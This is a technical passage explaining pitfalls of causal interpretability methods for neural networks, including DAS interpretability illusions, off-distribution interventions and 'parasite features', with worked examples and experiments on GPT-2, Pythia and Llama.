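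Makelov and colleagues concede this for their small example. They argue that in GPT-2 a similar change of axes would have to mix MLP activations with residual stream activations, although different components seem to do different jobs. They also think it unlikely that strong signals would cancel almost exactly in one MLP after another. The result with random weights supports them most directly, because a variable found in a random MLP can't be something the MLP learned.

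Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They read an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, given that the model gets over 90% of the sentences right. Their replication gave an IIA of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, so a researcher who relied on IIA would have correctly picked the residual stream. They add that the other measure can mislead, because a fall in the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a 50% reduction.

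However, GPT-2's preference is rarely so weak. On average it corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1, and reducing the preference by 46.7% would lower the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. This effect is real even if it seldom changes the answer, and several components with effects of that size could together change the answer.

In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues made the larger GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The swaps often worked, and again the effect disappeared without the nullspace part. But they trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that this supports only the trivial hypothesis that the model returns whatever answer the source has.

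Geiger is an author of both the reply and the version of Makelov and colleagues' paper that appeared at a conference in 2024, so the dispute did not divide the field into two camps.

### Hidden states that the network never produces

After the diagonal swap, the small network's hidden state is (3, 2, 1). No input produces this state, because the second neuron is zero for every input. But the legitimate swap of the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, because the first and third neurons are equal for every input. A swap can therefore be legitimate even if no input produces the resulting hidden state.

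In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study when it matters that interventions produce states outside the network's normal range. They first show how common such states are. Suppose the normal states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains the result of every swap. DAS uses the rotated axes, so swaps stay inside the normal range only if the rotated coordinates vary independently.

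They also measured the effect in a seven-billion-parameter language model, using Boundless DAS. The difference between the states after swaps and normal states was larger than the difference between two sets of normal states. Two other common kinds of intervention gave similar results.

Grant and colleagues call a deviation harmless when it doesn't change what the later layers compute. The unchanged first neuron in (1, 0, 5) is an example. Another is a coordinate that affects the output only through its sign, because a swap can give it an unusual size without changing the output.

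A deviation is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs of that kind. In the paper's example, a layer has three ReLU units, and the network classifies an input as A when their outputs sum to a positive number. Normal inputs of class A activate only the first unit or only the second, and inputs of class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B state changes the answer to A, but for one of the two class B states it does so through the third unit, which no normal input activates. The experiment gives the expected answer but doesn't show how the network recognises class A.

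The damage can also appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a separate context value helps decide between class A and a new class C. With normal states, the context value must exceed 1.25 for the network to output C. After the intervention activates the third unit, this threshold falls to 0.75. Tests that use only low context values would miss the change.

Whether a deviation is harmful depends on the claim. A hidden pathway may not matter if the claim is only that a certain direction controls the output, but it does matter if the claim is about how the network normally produces the output. Grant and colleagues have no general procedure for telling harmful deviations from harmless ones, so they tried to reduce all of them. They added a term to the DAS loss that pulls each swapped state towards the average of normal states with the intended variable values. In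 the seven-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this term reduced the deviation without lowering IIA.

In a synthetic task, they trained the rotation using only a version of the new term. IIA was 0.999, compared with 0.997 for the ordinary loss, and the deviation fell from 0.032 to 0.007. The rotation also worked better on groups of classes held out of training. A smaller deviation lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't eliminate it.

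### Parasite features

Neither of Makelov and colleagues' main experiments produced a direction that had a high IIA on new inputs but appeared unused by the network. *Parasite Features*, by Sutter, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, describes such cases and drops the requirement that one direction be disconnected.

*Parasite Features* defines two kinds of direction. A discriminative direction separates all inputs that have some property from all those that lack it, with a gap between the two groups. A steering direction controls the output, so that moving far enough along it makes the network give one answer and moving far enough the opposite way makes it give the alternative. An alignment map finds a parasite feature when it links a discriminative direction to a steering direction and the two are causally independent in the network.

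Suppose one axis of a hidden state encodes the gender of a sentence's subject, with −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". A second axis controls the verb, which is singular when the value on that axis is below 0 and plural when it is above 0. All the subjects are singular and have a value of −2 on the second axis. The false hypothesis is that "man" takes "is" and "woman" takes "are".

With "man" as the base, (−1, −2), and "woman" as the source, (1, −2), the difference is (2, 0). A swap along the diagonal adds (1, 1) and gives (0, −1), so the verb stays singular. A slanted projection can do better, because it chooses separately which difference to read and in which direction to move the state. The matrix

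$$E = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1.5 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

reads only the difference in gender and adds (2, 3). The new state is (1, 1), and the verb is plural. With the roles reversed, the state moves to (−1, −5) and the verb stays singular. The hypothesis gets the predicted result each time, although gender has no influence on the verb in this network.

The paper's theorem gives conditions under which some invertible linear map can always do this. If the two directions are perpendicular unit vectors $r$ (discriminative) and $s$ (steering), the swap is

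$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big[r^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big]\,(r + \lambda s).$$

The factor $\lambda$ must be large enough to change the answer when base and source differ in the property, but small enough to leave it alone when they don't. A suitable value exists if

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}} < \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}}.$$

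Along $r$, the two groups of inputs lie beyond $\pm\delta_{\text{disc}}$, and members of the same group differ by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$. Along $s$, the answer is certain beyond $\pm\delta_{\text{steer}}$, and every hidden state is at most $\varepsilon_{\max}$ from zero and at least $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ from each threshold. The condition is easy to meet when the groups are tight and well separated. In the example, any $\lambda$ above 1 works, and the matrix uses $\lambda = 1.5$.

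The theorem also requires the network to already give the answers that the hypothesis predicts, because swapping an input with itself changes nothing. Its list of assumptions omits this condition. A normal language model doesn't meet it for the gender hypothesis, since it continues "The woman" with a singular verb. In that experiment, the study therefore counts an unchanged preference as correct whenever base and source have the same gender.

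For rotations the conditions are stricter, because a rotation reads and moves along the same axis and so transfers only half the gap. The groups must be far enough apart that

$$\delta_{\text{disc}} > \varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}},$$

and the variation within each group, added up over both directions, must be less than $2\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$. In the example, genders at ±1 are too close together, but genders at ±3 would do: the diagonal swap would then end at (0, 1), where the verb is plural. The printed proof takes the difference of the two directions as its axis, which pushes the output the wrong way. With their sum, the argument works.

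### Gender and verbs, carries and sums

The first experiment tested the gender hypothesis on Pythia-1b, a language model with one billion parameters, using sentence beginnings such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". The second looked for the carry in two-digit addition, using Llama 3.1 8B, which answers over 99% of these problems correctly. The ones digits produce a carry in 27 + 64 but not in 18 + 11. If the model stores the carry as a separate variable, replacing the first problem's carry with the second's should change the first answer from 91 to 81.

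Pure rotations aligned both tasks poorly, but adding a two-dimensional stretch after the rotation was enough to align them. The stretch multiplies the first two rotated coordinates by a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix, leaves the others unchanged, and then swaps one coordinate. It adds only three parameters to the thousands in the rotation, but it allows the slanted projections that the theorem relies on.

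Pythia's success with the gender hypothesis is clearly spurious, since English verbs don't agree with gender. The carry is harder to judge, because a model that adds numbers might well use one. *Parasite Features* therefore trained the same kind of map on hypotheses that no sensible adding procedure would satisfy, in which the carry changes the answer by 1, 2, and so on up to 9. All of them reached at least 96.6%. Since the method can make the carry change the answer by 7 as easily as by 10, its success with 10 is little evidence that the model uses the carry that way. The model might still represent the carry in some other way, perhaps non-linearly.

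A third task used short reviews such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The map learned to control whether Llama labeled the sentiment positive or negative by swapping the topic between food and entertainment. On words that were not in its training data, the swap raised the ratio of the target label's probability to the other label's by a factor of 37.

In GPT2-medium, the best rotation for the gender task raised the odds of the target verb about 13-fold, slightly more than the best map with a stretch. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best map with a stretch raised them about 17-fold, compared with 8-fold for the best rotation. The paper leaves open whether the rotations in GPT2-medium had also found parasite features. If they had, the orthogonality constraint reduces that danger in some models but not in others.

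### Checks on a learned subspace

Testing on new inputs reveals when a subspace works only for its training examples. In the carry study *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, for example, intervening on the learned subspaces rarely produced the predicted answer on new problems, although probes could read the carry from the activations.

Parasite features can also pass a check on held-out examples. The gender, carry and sentiment maps all did, because the two directions each map links are general features of the model rather than accidents of the training set. Inputs of a different kind, such as the unseen classes in Grant and colleagues' experiment, are a harder test. Varying the context may also expose a change that was hidden before.

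A map of the outputs can reveal both the direction that separates the prompts and the direction that changes the answer. *Parasite Features* moved test prompts to points across the learned plane and recorded how the answer changed at each point. For gender and the carry, the two groups of prompts were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other, and the prompts themselves lay in a region where the answer did not change. For genuine subject-verb number agreement, each group of prompts lay inside the region that produced its own verb.

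Such a map is easy to read only in two dimensions, and one-dimensional DAS doesn't supply a second axis. Many of the points are also far from any normal hidden state, so the answers there may come from hidden pathways. The paper compares its suspicious cases with only one genuine feature, which is too few to tell how often the pattern would mislead.

Ablation tests whether the network needs the subspace. Removing the two-dimensional carry subspace from Llama's hidden states lowered its accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left accuracy at 99.12% on average. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so a model that depended on this subspace for its carries should have made far more mistakes.

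A small drop still does not prove that the subspace is unused, because other components sometimes compensate for a missing one. A large drop does not prove that the network uses it, either. In the three-neuron network, removing the misleading diagonal from $(x, 0, x)$ leaves $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, and the output falls to zero, exactly as it does after removing the third neuron. Removing a direction is equivalent to swapping in a source whose coordinate along it is zero, so it activates the dormant neuron just as a swap does. Removing the first two neurons together avoids this problem, because it leaves $(0, 0, x)$ and the output is still $x$. An ablation should therefore cover both the direction that separates the inputs and the one that changes the output. The two-dimensional carry subspace contains both. With one-dimensional DAS inside an MLP, a researcher can cover both by splitting the learned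 direction into its nullspace part and the remainder, then removing the plane they span.
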